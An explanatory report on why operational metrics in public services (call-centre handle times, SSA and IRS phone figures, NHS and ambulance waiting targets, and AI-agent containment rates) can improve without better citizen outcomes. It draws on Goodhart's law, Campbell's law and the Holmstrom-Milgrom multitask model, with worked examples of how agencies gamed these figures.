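# Choosing deployment metrics for AI in public services that track citizen outcomes

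## How a service figure can improve while people are not helped

Public agencies judge their services mostly by operational metrics, which are figures about the agency's own activity, such as minutes per call or cases closed per day. People come to an agency for an outcome, which is a change in their own situation, such as receiving the right payment, getting treatment or having the address on their record corrected. Operational metrics are easy to collect because telephone systems and case software produce them automatically. Outcomes take more work to track because they happen later and elsewhere, such as in a person's bank account or health.

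The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, publishes typical service figures. According to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), the average wait for an answer on its national phone line was 5.6 minutes in the year to September 2026, down from 28 minutes two years earlier. No caller got a busy signal in the last six months of the year, and automated systems handled 40% of calls. The average time to process a first disability claim fell by 40 days, or 17%, and the backlog of such claims shrank by 23%. These are large changes in the agency's own activity, but they don't show how many callers got what they needed or how many claims the agency decided correctly. A few months earlier, the agency's commissioner had responded to complaints about staffing cuts and long waits by saying that things were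 getting better, according to ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026).

Agencies now apply similar figures to AI agents. An AI agent uses a language model (a program that has learned to write replies from large amounts of text) to talk with a person, and can look up or change records to deal with a request. The US Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, uses one for about 100,000 conversations a month. Its supplier, Salesforce, says the agent resolved 96% of inquiries without passing them to staff, according to Robles (2026), in *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month*. That figure does not measure whether travellers got the right answer, which is harder to determine.

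Some agencies do try to measure whether people are helped. Britain's Government Digital Service ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions on tax, benefits and visas, and more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions. The team measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and user trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* adds that reviewers read over 1,000 questions and answers by hand. An accurate answer is much closer to an outcome than a short queue is, but it is still not the outcome for someone who needed a payment. The service is now exploring "agentic" features that would let people complete transactions in the chat.

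### One request, from need to payment

In a hypothetical case, Ruth receives £400 a month in housing benefit. On 3 March her employer cuts her hours, which entitles her to £620 a month. Several stages separate the cut in her hours from the higher payment, and agencies take their usual figures at different stages.

| Stage | What happens to Ruth | Figure commonly taken there |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Her income falls | None |
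| Attempt | She rings, waits, hangs up, and tries again two days later | Busy rate; share of callers who hang up |
| Contact | A person or an AI agent answers | Average speed of answer |
| Handling | She explains the change and sends her payslips | Handle time; containment rate |
| Decision | The office sets a new amount | Processing time; decisions per day |
| Closure | The office marks the case as finished | Cases closed; backlog |
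| Correct payment | £620 a month, with the arrears since March, reaches her account | Seldom any |

Handle time is the average time a staff member spends on a contact, including the paperwork afterwards. The containment rate is the share of contacts that end with the automated system and never reach a member of staff.

Every figure in the table could look excellent while Ruth still receives £400. The AI agent could answer in two seconds and finish the conversation in four minutes without a member of staff joining, and the office could close the case the same afternoon with the wrong income on file. Ruth needs a correct resolution, which means that she gets the result the rules entitle her to, gets it in time, and does not have to come back for it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two are met. The office might set the wrong amount, such as £520, or pay the right amount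 too late, in August, or pay it promptly but only after her fourth call. Correct resolution also differs from satisfaction. If the rules had given Ruth no increase, a clear and prompt refusal would have been correct, even if she disliked it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A figure may track outcomes reasonably well as long as nobody has a stake in it. It tends to track them less well once an agency makes it a target, meaning a level that staff, managers or suppliers gain by reaching or lose by missing.

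The best-known statement of this problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy, and each country picked the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls, in a short text reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant the remark, printed in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), as a throwaway line based on limited observation. Most people now know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: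 "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart gives two reasons why a service figure can improve while people are not helped. The familiar one is that those under a target change their behaviour to meet it. The other is that the authorities who set the target also want to show success, so they may ignore manipulation they notice. An agency that audits its own figures has the same temptation.

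Campbell's law comes from the evaluation of social programmes. In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it becomes, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it should track. Campbell went further than Goodhart's remark that the figure stops being informative, arguing that the service gets worse as well. In one of his examples, an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to hurried interviews and poor placements. Campbell took such examples seriously but admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

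Under either law, a target can still help at first. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, write that a metric can be used to improve a system until people push on it so hard that further effort becomes useless or harmful. Cutting a telephone wait from 28 minutes to ten probably helps nearly everyone who calls, but cutting it from two minutes to one may use staff time that would have done more good elsewhere.

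### Why effort moves to the measured task

For a mechanism, the standard source is Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. The "agent" of the title is anyone who works on another's behalf, so "worker" is the safer word here. Suppose a caseworker puts effort t₁ into a task the employer can measure, say getting through calls quickly, and effort t₂ into one it cannot, say checking that the new benefit amount is right. The wage is

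w = αx + β, with x = t₁ + ε.

Here x is the measured result, ε is random error, β is fixed pay and α is the reward for each unit of measured result. The effort costs the caseworker C(t₁, t₂), in fatigue for instance. The caseworker chooses t₁ and t₂ to make αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂) as large as possible, and at the best choice

C₁ = α and C₂ = 0,

where C₁ and C₂ stand for the cost of a little more effort on each task. The model allows people to do some work willingly without a bonus, so t₂ can be well above zero even though nobody pays for it.

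When the employer raises α, effort on the measured task rises. To keep C₂ at zero, effort on the unmeasured task has to change by −C₁₂/C₂₂ for each unit that t₁ rises. C₂₂ is positive because each further unit of checking is harder than the last, so the direction of the change depends on the sign of C₁₂. If working faster makes careful checking more of a strain, C₁₂ is positive. The two tasks are then substitutes that compete for the same time and attention, and a stronger reward for speed reduces checking.

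In an invented example, the caseworker gives 4 units of effort to each task when there is no bonus, with C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = ½. A reward of α = 1.5 then raises effort on the measured task, t₁, from 4 to 6 and lowers effort on checking, t₂, from 4 to 3. The manager sees the measured result rise by half, but the reports don't show that checking has fallen by a quarter.

What reward should the employer offer, knowing this? The paper's answer is

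α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)],

where B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The top line is what matters most here: the value of the extra speed, less the value of the checking it drives out. With the numbers above, if a unit of checking is worth twice a unit of speed, the top line is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0. The best bonus for speed is then nothing at all, even if the employer can measure speed perfectly.

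Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case where workers find an hour of effort equally burdensome whichever task they spend it on. Their example is a building contractor who can finish on time, which the homeowner can measure, or take care over details, which the homeowner cannot. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then leads the contractor to put all their effort into that. If the job is worthless without care over details, a fixed fee is best. Their evidence for the theory is indirect. It comes largely from the contracts firms choose, such as electronics companies employing their own sales staff where individual sales are hard to measure. They did not observe workers shifting effort between tasks.

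The prediction fails when the tasks are complements (C₁₂ is negative). A caseworker who reads the whole file before ringing back may find both the call and the check easier. If C₁₂ is −½ in the example above, the same bonus raises checking from 4 to 5.

It also weakens when staff care about both tasks, since a caseworker who cares whether Ruth is paid properly gives up less of the checking. *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance* (Khan, 2023) reports a randomised trial with the government of Pakistan that assigned health workers in 710 communities to training that strengthened their sense of the organisation's mission, to bonuses for home visits, or to both. The bonuses improved only home visits, while the training also improved tasks that carried no bonus. Workers who got both made smaller gains in home visits than workers who got the bonus alone, which is roughly what one would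 expect if they were spending more of their effort on the rest of the job. The published version (2025) reports that the training also improved the health of children in the communities served. This is one trial of one kind of worker, but it measured an outcome as well as activity.

The worker in the model could also be a company. A supplier that earns a bonus for every conversation its AI agent keeps away from staff has to decide how to divide its engineers' time between keeping conversations away and getting the answers right.

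### Four ways for the figure and the outcome to part

Neglect of the unmeasured task is only one route. There are four in all, and they recur in the evidence on call centres, NHS waiting times and benefits quotas. In Ruth's case they might look like this:

- Leaving people out of the count: the office averages waiting time over answered calls, so the 40 minutes Ruth waited before hanging up never enter the average.
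- Stopping the clock early: the office closes her case on the day it posts her a form, and the money arrives eleven weeks later.
- Trading care for speed: the caseworker skips the second payslip to keep the call short, and sets £520 instead of £620.
- Passing the work to someone else, including the citizen: the AI agent ends the chat by telling Ruth to get a letter from the tax office, though the agency could have looked up her earnings itself.

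Trading care for speed, as the multitask model describes, changes the service Ruth gets. Leaving people out and stopping the clock early can improve the figure without changing the service. Either may be gaming, which means improving the reported figure while the service it stands for stays the same or gets worse, but either may also be innocent. For example, somebody set up the telephone report years ago to cover answered calls, and nobody has looked at its denominator (the group over which the office calculates the rate) since.

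A single mistake can improve two service figures at once. If a caseworker gets Ruth's payment wrong, she calls again. The office answers quickly because the morning is quiet, and the call is short because she only wants to know why the amount is wrong. Average handle time falls and the number of calls answered rises, both because of the original mistake.

### Why speed matters to the person waiting

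Speed matters to citizens as well as to the agency. Ruth is £220 short every month until the office acts, which comes to about £560 over eleven weeks. Arrears later make up that sum, but they do not cover a late fee on her rent. A patient whose treatment comes late may be sicker by then. The definition of correct resolution therefore includes a condition about time.

The Social Security Administration's processing time fell by 40 days, or 17%, which implies an average of roughly 235 days before and 195 after. A disabled person with a valid claim benefits from a decision almost six weeks sooner, provided that decisions are as accurate as they were. Delays of seconds seem to matter to people too, though less. GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to reply, partly because its designers gave up some speed for accuracy. Government Transformation reports that most users found this acceptable,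 but that satisfaction was higher when testers simulated a faster reply.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's comparison of building contracts suggests when an agency can reward speed safely. Home-repair contracts rarely include a bonus or penalty for finishing on time, even though delays are common and miserable to live with. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom favour the explanation that commercial buyers can specify the quality they want and check that they got it, so a contractor who hurries cannot easily cut corners. An agency that wants to reward fast benefit decisions would also need to be able to check whether the amounts are right.

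## Handle time and answer times in call centres

Call-centre managers track how long callers wait for an adviser (answer time) and how long the adviser spends on each call (handle time). Handle time is easier to turn into a target for individual staff, because the phone system records it for every adviser. *Customer service* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found that conversation made up only 62% of handle time at HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, in 2022-23. Work such as writing notes or escalating a query took up the rest.

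Call centres need to know their average handle time to plan staffing, because workload is the number of calls multiplied by handle time. HMRC's advisers answered 26.3 million calls in 2019-20 and spent an average of 11 minutes 24 seconds on each, which makes 5.0 million hours of work. If 100 calls arrive between nine and ten and each takes 12 minutes, the centre has 20 hours of work to cover in that hour. It needs at least 20 advisers, and in practice several more because calls arrive in bunches. At nine minutes a call, the minimum would be 15. A centre that gets its handle time wrong leaves either callers queuing or advisers idle, so agencies have good reason to collect the figure whatever else they measure.

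### Handle time as a target for individual staff

Suppose a manager tells advisers to cut their average handle time from 12 minutes to 9. Some of the reduction may be harmless, because advisers can learn the software better or stop asking for details already on the screen. After that, the quickest ways to save time are to end calls before the problem is solved, transfer callers to another team, or skip the notes the next adviser will need.

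These shortcuts mostly take up other people's time. When a caller rings back, a colleague usually answers, and the extra minutes count towards the colleague's average. Similarly, if one adviser talks for three minutes and transfers the call to another, who talks for ten, the centre may record two calls averaging six and a half minutes, although the caller has spent 13 minutes talking and has probably queued twice.

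This argument rests on Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model and on arithmetic. The public audits of tax and benefit phone lines show how often calls end too early, which is the harm one would expect from a handle-time target. They do not test the argument, because none compared advisers who had such a target with advisers who did not.

### Minutes per solved problem

A better figure divides staff time by the number of problems solved instead of the number of calls taken. Let h be the handle time and p the first-contact resolution, which is the share of problems that one contact settles with no return. Assume that everyone whose problem remains unsolved rings back, and that each return call has the same chance p of success. Everyone makes a first call, a share 1 − p make a second, a share (1 − p)² make a third, and so on. The average number of calls per problem is then

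1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p,

and since each call takes h minutes,

minutes per solved problem = h/p.

The table applies this to three invented call centres. The last column assumes that callers queue for ten minutes each time they ring.

| Handle time | First-contact resolution | Calls per solved problem | Staff minutes per solved problem | Caller's minutes in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
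| 12 minutes | 80% | 1.25 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 9 minutes | 60% | 1.67 | 15 | 16.7 |
| 9 minutes | 50% | 2 | 18 | 20 |

A centre that cuts average handle time from 12 minutes to nine saves no staff time if first-contact resolution falls from 80% to 60%. Its reports still look much better, because handle time is down by a quarter and staff answer a third more calls for the same number of problems. Its callers are worse off, because they have to ring and queue more often. If resolution falls to 50%, each solved problem takes a fifth more staff time than before. A cut in handle time saves staff time only if first-contact resolution falls proportionally less than handle time does.

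Neither assumption holds exactly. Problems left unsolved after a first call are probably harder than average, so the staff time per problem is higher than h/p. If 60% of first calls succeed but only 40% of later ones do, a centre with nine-minute calls needs an average of two calls per problem. That takes 18 minutes of staff time, compared with the 15 given by h/p.

Some callers also give up. Suppose that in the centre with 50% resolution, four in ten unsuccessful callers never try again. The average caller then uses only about 13 minutes of staff time, less than the 15 minutes at the centre with 12-minute calls. But only 71% of callers get their problem solved, and the staff time per solved problem is still 18 minutes. An agency that divides its costs by the number of callers will therefore seem to save money whenever people abandon their claims. Dividing by the number of solved problems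 avoids this error.

In the first 11 months of 2023-24, HMRC's advisers took an average of 15 minutes 4 seconds per call, and 71% of surveyed callers who had dealt with an adviser said they had achieved what they needed to that day. That is about 21 minutes of adviser time per solved problem, assuming the respondents were typical and were right that the matter was finished.

### Why HMRC's calls got longer

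Between 2019-20 and 2022-23, HMRC's average handle time rose by 21%, from 11 minutes 24 seconds to 13 minutes 48 seconds, while the number of calls its advisers answered fell by 22%. From April to July 2026 the average was 16 minutes 51 seconds (HMRC, 2026), 48% more than in 2019-20.

A rise like this need not mean that anyone is working more slowly. HMRC has tried for years to move simple queries online and keep its advisers for harder ones. Suppose a phone line gets 60 easy calls of six minutes each and 40 hard calls of 20 minutes each, an average of 11.6 minutes. If half of the easy calls move online, advisers spend as long as before on each kind of call, but the average rises to 14 minutes, also a rise of 21%. Their total work falls by about 16%. Holding them to the old average would push them to rush the hard calls.

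The National Audit Office thinks this shift and more complicated tax affairs contributed to HMRC's longer calls. It also lists possible causes such as less efficient advisers and callers who raise several issues at once when they finally get through. HMRC has found it difficult to distinguish between these causes.

Published totals show that advisers answered 5.8 million fewer calls in 2022-23 than in 2019-20 but spent only about 17 million fewer minutes on calls. If the loss of easy calls fully explained the rise in average handle time, the missing calls would have averaged roughly three minutes each, including notes. That seems very short for an average, so the remaining calls probably got longer as well. The same calculation for 2022-23 to 2023-24 gives about nine minutes per missing call, which is much more plausible.

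An agency that gives its easiest queries to an AI agent should expect its staff's handle time to rise, because the calls left to them are harder. To judge whether staff have become slower, it has to compare calls of the same kind.

### Failure demand at HMRC

Many of the calls that HMRC's advisers take are failure demand, meaning contacts that exist only because the agency failed to do something, or to do it right, earlier. HMRC estimates that 72% of the calls it received in 2023-24 were of this kind, up from 65% in 2018-19. A minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2025), puts the share at 70% in 2022-23, 72% in 2023-24 and 76% in 2024-25. (The answer also states that no data exist for 2021-22 or earlier, which is hard to square with the National Audit Office's figure for 2018-19.)

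HMRC's wide definition includes calls that follow its own delays and errors, but also calls from people who want reassurance, who are chasing progress before HMRC's deadline has passed, or whose own mistake led to a penalty. The minister's answer adds callers who could in theory have found the information in online guidance, and describes the calls as essential in helping people pay the right tax. The 72% is therefore well above the share of calls caused by HMRC's mistakes, which nobody has measured. HMRC knows that at least 13% of all calls are from people chasing progress, but has no counts for the other causes and does not know what these calls cost. The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC measure its own failures separately from customers' errors and make a plan to reduce each.

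Failure demand as a share of calls, like average handle time, also depends on which calls move online. HMRC expects this share to keep growing because its digital services take over routine transactions. In 2022-23, failure demand made up 70% of 38.3 million calls, or 26.8 million. In 2023-24, it made up 72% of roughly 36.5 million calls, or 26.3 million, so the share rose while the number fell slightly. An agency that wants to know whether it is causing less trouble would do better to measure these calls relative to the work that caused them, for example per 1,000 tax returns.

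### How Social Security averages its waiting times

To report an average answer time, an agency has to decide when the clock starts and whose waiting counts. HMRC starts the clock once the caller has listened to the automated messages and chosen from the menu, according to another ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2026). In the winter of 2023-24 those messages took about three minutes per call. HMRC's average covers only the calls that an adviser answered. The published figure for 2022-23 was 16 minutes 24 seconds, but adding the time people spent in the queue before hanging up raises it to 20 minutes 28 seconds per answered call. HMRC also cut off callers who had waited 70 minutes, 43,690 of them in the first 11 months of 2023-24, and left their waits out of the average.

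The choices matter much more at the US Social Security Administration. At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the agency's Office of the Inspector General examined its national phone line from October 2024 to September 2025 and published the results in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The agency reports an "average speed of answer", which it defines as the time callers actively wait on hold before they speak to an employee. If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers to call the person back. Anyone who accepts the first offer counts as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

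Most people who reached an employee accepted one. Employees answered 9.3 million callers who had stayed on the line and called back 23.8 million others, so 28% held and 72% got a callback. The agency does track how long callbacks take, but leaves that time out of its average speed of answer. Putting the two groups back together gives a very different average. For October 2024, in minutes, it is

0.28 × 51 + 0.72 × 109 ≈ 93,

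where 51 is the average wait of those who held and 109 the average wait for a callback. The table repeats the sum for the worst month and the last month of the year, with all times in minutes.

| Month | Reported average | Average for callers who held | Average wait for a callback | Approximate average for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 13 | 51 | 109 | 93 |
| January 2025 | 30 | 100 | 152 | 137 |
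| September 2025 | 7 | 19 | 62 | 50 |

The last column is approximate because it applies the year's shares to individual months. Judging by the reported averages, the share of people who held seems to have risen from about a quarter in October to over a third in September. With that higher share, the September figure would be about 46 minutes.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General recalculated the published figures and found them accurate by the agency's definition. It also found that service had improved, and both the reported wait and the approximate wider average fell by nearly half over the year. But someone who read that the average wait was seven minutes would have been badly misled about how long it would take to speak to a person.

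The agency's definition has some merit, because waiting an hour for a callback while doing something else is easier than sitting on hold, and many people would choose it over a 19-minute hold. But they still have to be free to answer, and the agency does not tell them how long the wait will be. The system stops calling after three attempts. If employees have not made a callback by the end of the day, the agency cancels it instead of carrying it over to the next morning.

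The agency's wait averages exclude calls that ended without service. In about 25 million such calls in the year, the caller hung up, missed a callback, never got one, or heard a message to try later because the queues were full. Employees served about 33 million callers, so roughly four in ten calls seeking an employee failed. The share of people who failed to get through may differ, since one person may have called several times. In September 2025, callers who gave up in the queue had waited 22 minutes on average, compared with 19 minutes for those who got through.

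The improvement also took staff away from other work, which the phone figures do not cover. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 local office staff a day to the national line, and the reported average fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. On those days the staff do none of their usual work, such as serving visitors. Managers said they had seen no major problems in local offices, but the auditors did not check.

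The agency also added and removed phone measures on its website during the year, when it had five commissioners or acting commissioners. Its staff told the auditors that the changes followed what each leadership considered most important. If the agency still counts accepted callbacks as zero-minute waits, the 5.6-minute average it announced for the year to September 2026 also understates how long people wait to speak to someone.

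### The IRS level of service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, relied on a different figure for over two decades. Its "level of service" was the percentage of calls to its Accounts Management lines, which handle questions about individual tax accounts, that a live representative answered. In the 2025 filing season the IRS beat its goal of 85%. However, *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up?*, by Johnson and Holtzblatt, explains that the measure left out many calls, so it did not show what share of all callers got through. It excluded about 11 million calls to other lines, or 30% of that season's total, including calls about overdue balances and debt collection. It also excluded calls that the IRS sent to automated responses, and many hang-ups.

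Wider denominators give much lower figures. Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, whose office monitors how the IRS treats taxpayers, counted nearly 104 million calls in the year to September 2025. Employees answered all but about 75 million of them, or about 28%. *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, uses a narrower count of call attempts, in which representatives answered more than 28 million out of 68 million, or about 41%. Many of the unanswered callers may have wanted only a recorded message or the status of a refund, so 28% probably understates how well the IRS served callers, though 85% greatly overstated it.

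The IRS also arranged its staff around the filing season, when the level of service got the most attention. The representatives who answer the phones also enter data from paper returns and reply to letters, many of them about refunds that the IRS has frozen. After the April filing deadline, the IRS shifts priority from the phones to other work, and its level of service for the whole year tends to be lower than for the season. Johnson and Holtzblatt doubt that a high score for phone service will satisfy taxpayers if refunds are late.

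The IRS calculated that it needed 3,500 new representatives to reach an 85% level of service again in 2026. It hired only two-thirds of them, and a government shutdown slowed their training, so it lowered the goal to 70%. Shortly afterwards, in January 2026, its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, announced that the agency would replace the level of service with the average speed of answer, the share of callers who hang up, and the time people spend on the line.

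These measures are closer to what a caller experiences, and Bisignano described them as covering the whole agency, so they might include the lines that the old figure excluded. Johnson and Holtzblatt ask how the IRS will count someone who hears an automated answer before asking for a person, and whether "time on the line" includes the wait.

An agency can improve its average speed of answer, abandonment rate and handle time without helping more people. Average speed of answer falls if callbacks count as zero wait time, as they do at Social Security. The abandonment rate falls if more callers get a busy message, because callers who never join the queue cannot abandon it. Handle time falls when representatives end calls early.

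### What happens on answered calls

A call counts as answered whatever happens after the representative picks up. To find out what does happen, TIGTA's auditors listened to 200 recordings from five IRS phone lines, which they drew at random from nearly 3.8 million calls between February and May 2025. They judged that 52 of the 200, or 26%, fell below the standard that the IRS sets for its staff. Nine of the 52 had more than one fault, so the faults add up to 63:

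| Fault | Number | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Call dropped, disconnected or not transferred | 22 | 8 dropped, 5 ended by the representative, 9 promised transfers that never happened |
| Very long hold | 20 | Between 7 and 35 minutes, against guidance of 5 to 7 |
| Inaccurate information | 14 | For example, too few questions to understand the problem |
| Discourteous service | 7 | Rudeness, jargon or background noise |

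The auditors sampled 100 calls from each of two groups of lines. On the Compliance Services lines, which handle debts and under-reported income, 18% fell short, compared with 34% on the Accounts Management lines. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence ranges are wide, at about 8% to 37% for Compliance Services and about 21% to 48% for Accounts Management. The sample therefore does not firmly establish that one group is worse than the other. Scaled up to all the recorded calls, the best estimate is that about a million calls fell short in three months.

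Wrong answers made up a minority of these faults. The auditors found inaccurate information in 14 calls, or 7%, and concluded that callers generally got accurate and polite service. They also counted a call as a failure if a hold broke the guidance, even if the caller waited 20 minutes while a representative researched an unusual case and then got the right information.

The 22 dropped, disconnected or untransferred calls, 11% of the sample, are more worrying, because these callers were cut off with their problem unresolved or never reached the person they needed. Hanging up early also shortens a representative's handle time. IRS managers said the causes might include system faults and human error, and that some representatives may have ended calls on purpose. Staff were not generally required to record disconnected calls, so managers could not see how often they happened or why.

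The sampled calls overlap with the filing season in which the IRS beat its 85% goal, so the two figures can be roughly combined. If representatives answered 85 of every 100 counted Accounts Management calls, and 66% of the answered calls met the standard, about 56 of the 100 callers got through and had an acceptable call. With sampling error, the number could be from 44 to 67. The two figures do not cover exactly the same phone lines and dates, and the recordings cannot show whether the IRS later corrected the caller's account.

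HMRC's own checks show a similar gap between breaking procedure and giving a wrong answer. In 2023-24 its staff reviewed about 0.1% of customer contacts and found that advisers had not fully followed procedures in 34% of them, but judged 97% to be financially accurate. The 97% somewhat overstates HMRC's accuracy, because the sample included requests that cannot be financially wrong, such as a change of address. The National Audit Office notes that HMRC cannot calculate a rate that excludes them.

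HMRC has since become much easier to reach by phone. According to HMRC, the share of attempts to speak to an adviser that succeeded rose from 71.5% in 2024-25 to 85.1% in 2025-26, and the average speed of answer fell from 18 minutes 38 seconds to 12 minutes 35 seconds. *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, reports that HMRC met its target for answering calls for the first time since 2017-18. Callers seem to have appreciated the improvement, as satisfaction with the phone service rose from 43.5% in 2023-24 to an average of 57.3% from April to July 2026.

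It is much less clear whether more callers get their problem solved. In those four months of 2026, 62.3% of surveyed phone customers said they had managed to do what they needed, against 87.0% of those who used digital services. Part of that gap must come from the harder problems that people bring to the phone. But accountants and tax advisers, who call HMRC as part of their work and can tell when a case is resolved, also report low resolution rates. ICAEW's *Agents continue to report low resolution rates when contacting HMRC* (2026) reports that in December 2026 their professional bodies called on HMRC to match better access to its staff with more effective resolution of issues.

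## The NHS four-hour emergency target

Delay can do more harm in a hospital emergency department than on a phone line. England's National Health Service (NHS) has had a target for limiting such delays for over 20 years, and economists have studied whether it affected patient survival.

When a patient arrives at an accident and emergency department (A&E), the hospital has four hours to admit them to a ward, transfer them elsewhere or discharge them. The four hours include examination and treatment, so the target limits the whole stay as well as the wait to see a doctor.

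Hospitals had to meet the four-hour target for 90% of patients from March 2003 and 98% from January 2005, according to Bevan and Hood's *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). The government lowered the level to 95% in 2010. According to a briefing carried by PoliticsHome, England met the standard from 2004-05 until 2013-14. Performance then fell, and in December 2019 only 79.8% of patients left within four hours, a record low at the time. In March 2026 about 77% did, against a target for that month of 78%, according to the Nuffield Trust's *NHS performance dashboard* (2026). The national figures exclude 14 hospital trusts (the bodies that run NHS hospitals) from May 2019 to May 2023, while those trusts tested alternative measures.

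NHS organisations faced heavy pressure to meet the target in its early years. From 2001 the government rated them from zero to three stars each year, based mainly on a few key targets, and the chief executives of zero-rated trusts risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

The reported share of patients spending more than four hours in A&E fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004, although more people were coming. Patient satisfaction also rose. *Emergency department crowding*, a systematic review, includes a study of 735,588 visits to 15 English hospitals over four years, in which the share of patients leaving within four hours rose from 83.9% to 96.3%. The median time in A&E for patients admitted to a ward fell by 25 minutes.

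### Ways round the four-hour limit

Some of the improvement came from tactics that had little to do with better care. Bevan and Hood describe hospitals that drafted in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while the government was measuring performance. Others left patients queuing in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours, which delayed the start of the clock and kept the ambulances from other emergencies. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency admission, and some staff met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

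In 2004-05, official figures showed that 96% of patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Some will have misjudged the time, and others may have counted time spent waiting for a porter after the hospital had recorded them as leaving, but a 19-point gap is hard to explain by memory alone.

The target's effect is most visible in when patients leave. In 2011-12 and 2012-13, more than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the limit, according to *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute. This spike can have several causes. A doctor may decide sooner, which helps the patient. A nurse may move the patient to a short-stay unit, where the wait continues but no longer counts as emergency department time. Or a clerk may record a departure at 3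 hours 58 minutes for someone who is still in a cubicle.

Nobody knew how common each kind of gaming was, because no one systematically audited the data, much of which came from the organisations being rated. Bevan and Hood call this an "audit hole" and suggest that ministers who wanted good results had little reason to fill it. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures, but these percentages come from spot checks and inspections of different services and can't be combined into an estimate for the whole NHS.

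Their most serious example concerns another waiting-time target. Eye services in Bristol met a limit on waits for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no limit. At least 25 patients are thought to have lost their vision over two years as a result. The figure for new patients was correct, but it did not cover the follow-up patients who were harmed.

### The eight-minute ambulance target

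Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies, known as category A calls, within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996 but had little effect until it counted towards star ratings at the end of 2002. Among 17 English ambulance trusts with comparable records, the number that beat 75% rose from one in the year to March 2000 to 14 in the year to March 2005. Wales had the same target without the ratings, and its response rate stayed at about 50% from 2001 to 2004. This comparison is good evidence that the pressure from the ratings had an effect.

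It is less clear how much faster ambulances became. Inspectors found that a third of English trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Those trusts' records showed a jump in responses just before eight minutes and a sharp drop just after, whereas accurate records show a gradual decline from one minute to the next. Trusts also decided which calls were category A, and the share ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some allegedly moved their depots from the countryside into towns, where an ambulance can reach more people in eight minutes, leaving rural patients to wait longer.

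The government had a strong clinical reason to choose an eight-minute target for ambulances, because meeting it could save as many as 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 with heart attacks, according to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. Changing a recorded response time from nine minutes to seven would help meet the target without saving any of those lives.

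### New Zealand's six-hour target

New Zealand brought in a similar rule in 2009, asking hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) compared records from four hospitals before and after the rule, covering 2007 to 2012, and used 68 interviews with managers and clinicians. The interviewer never asked about gaming, but staff at all four hospitals brought it up.

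The records provided three signs of gaming. The first is the share of patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes whose record shows exactly 360. About 10% should, and a higher share suggests that staff wrote down the limit instead of the real time. This share peaked at 24% at Hospital 2. The second is the height of the spike at six hours, which is the share of admitted patients who left in the quarter-hour ending at six hours, minus the average for the quarter-hours on either side. If 9% left in that quarter-hour, 4% in the one before and 2% in the one after, the spike is 6 points. The third is the share of patients with a stay of under 15 minutes, which is high when a hospital sends people straight to a short-stay unit but still counts them as emergency patients.

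| Hospital | Left within six hours, April to June 2009 | Left within six hours, October to December 2012 | Height of the spike, 2012 | Stays under 15 minutes, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | Over 8 points | No unusual number |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | About 4 points | No unusual number |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | About 4 points | No unusual number |
| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | About 4 points | 24% of patients |

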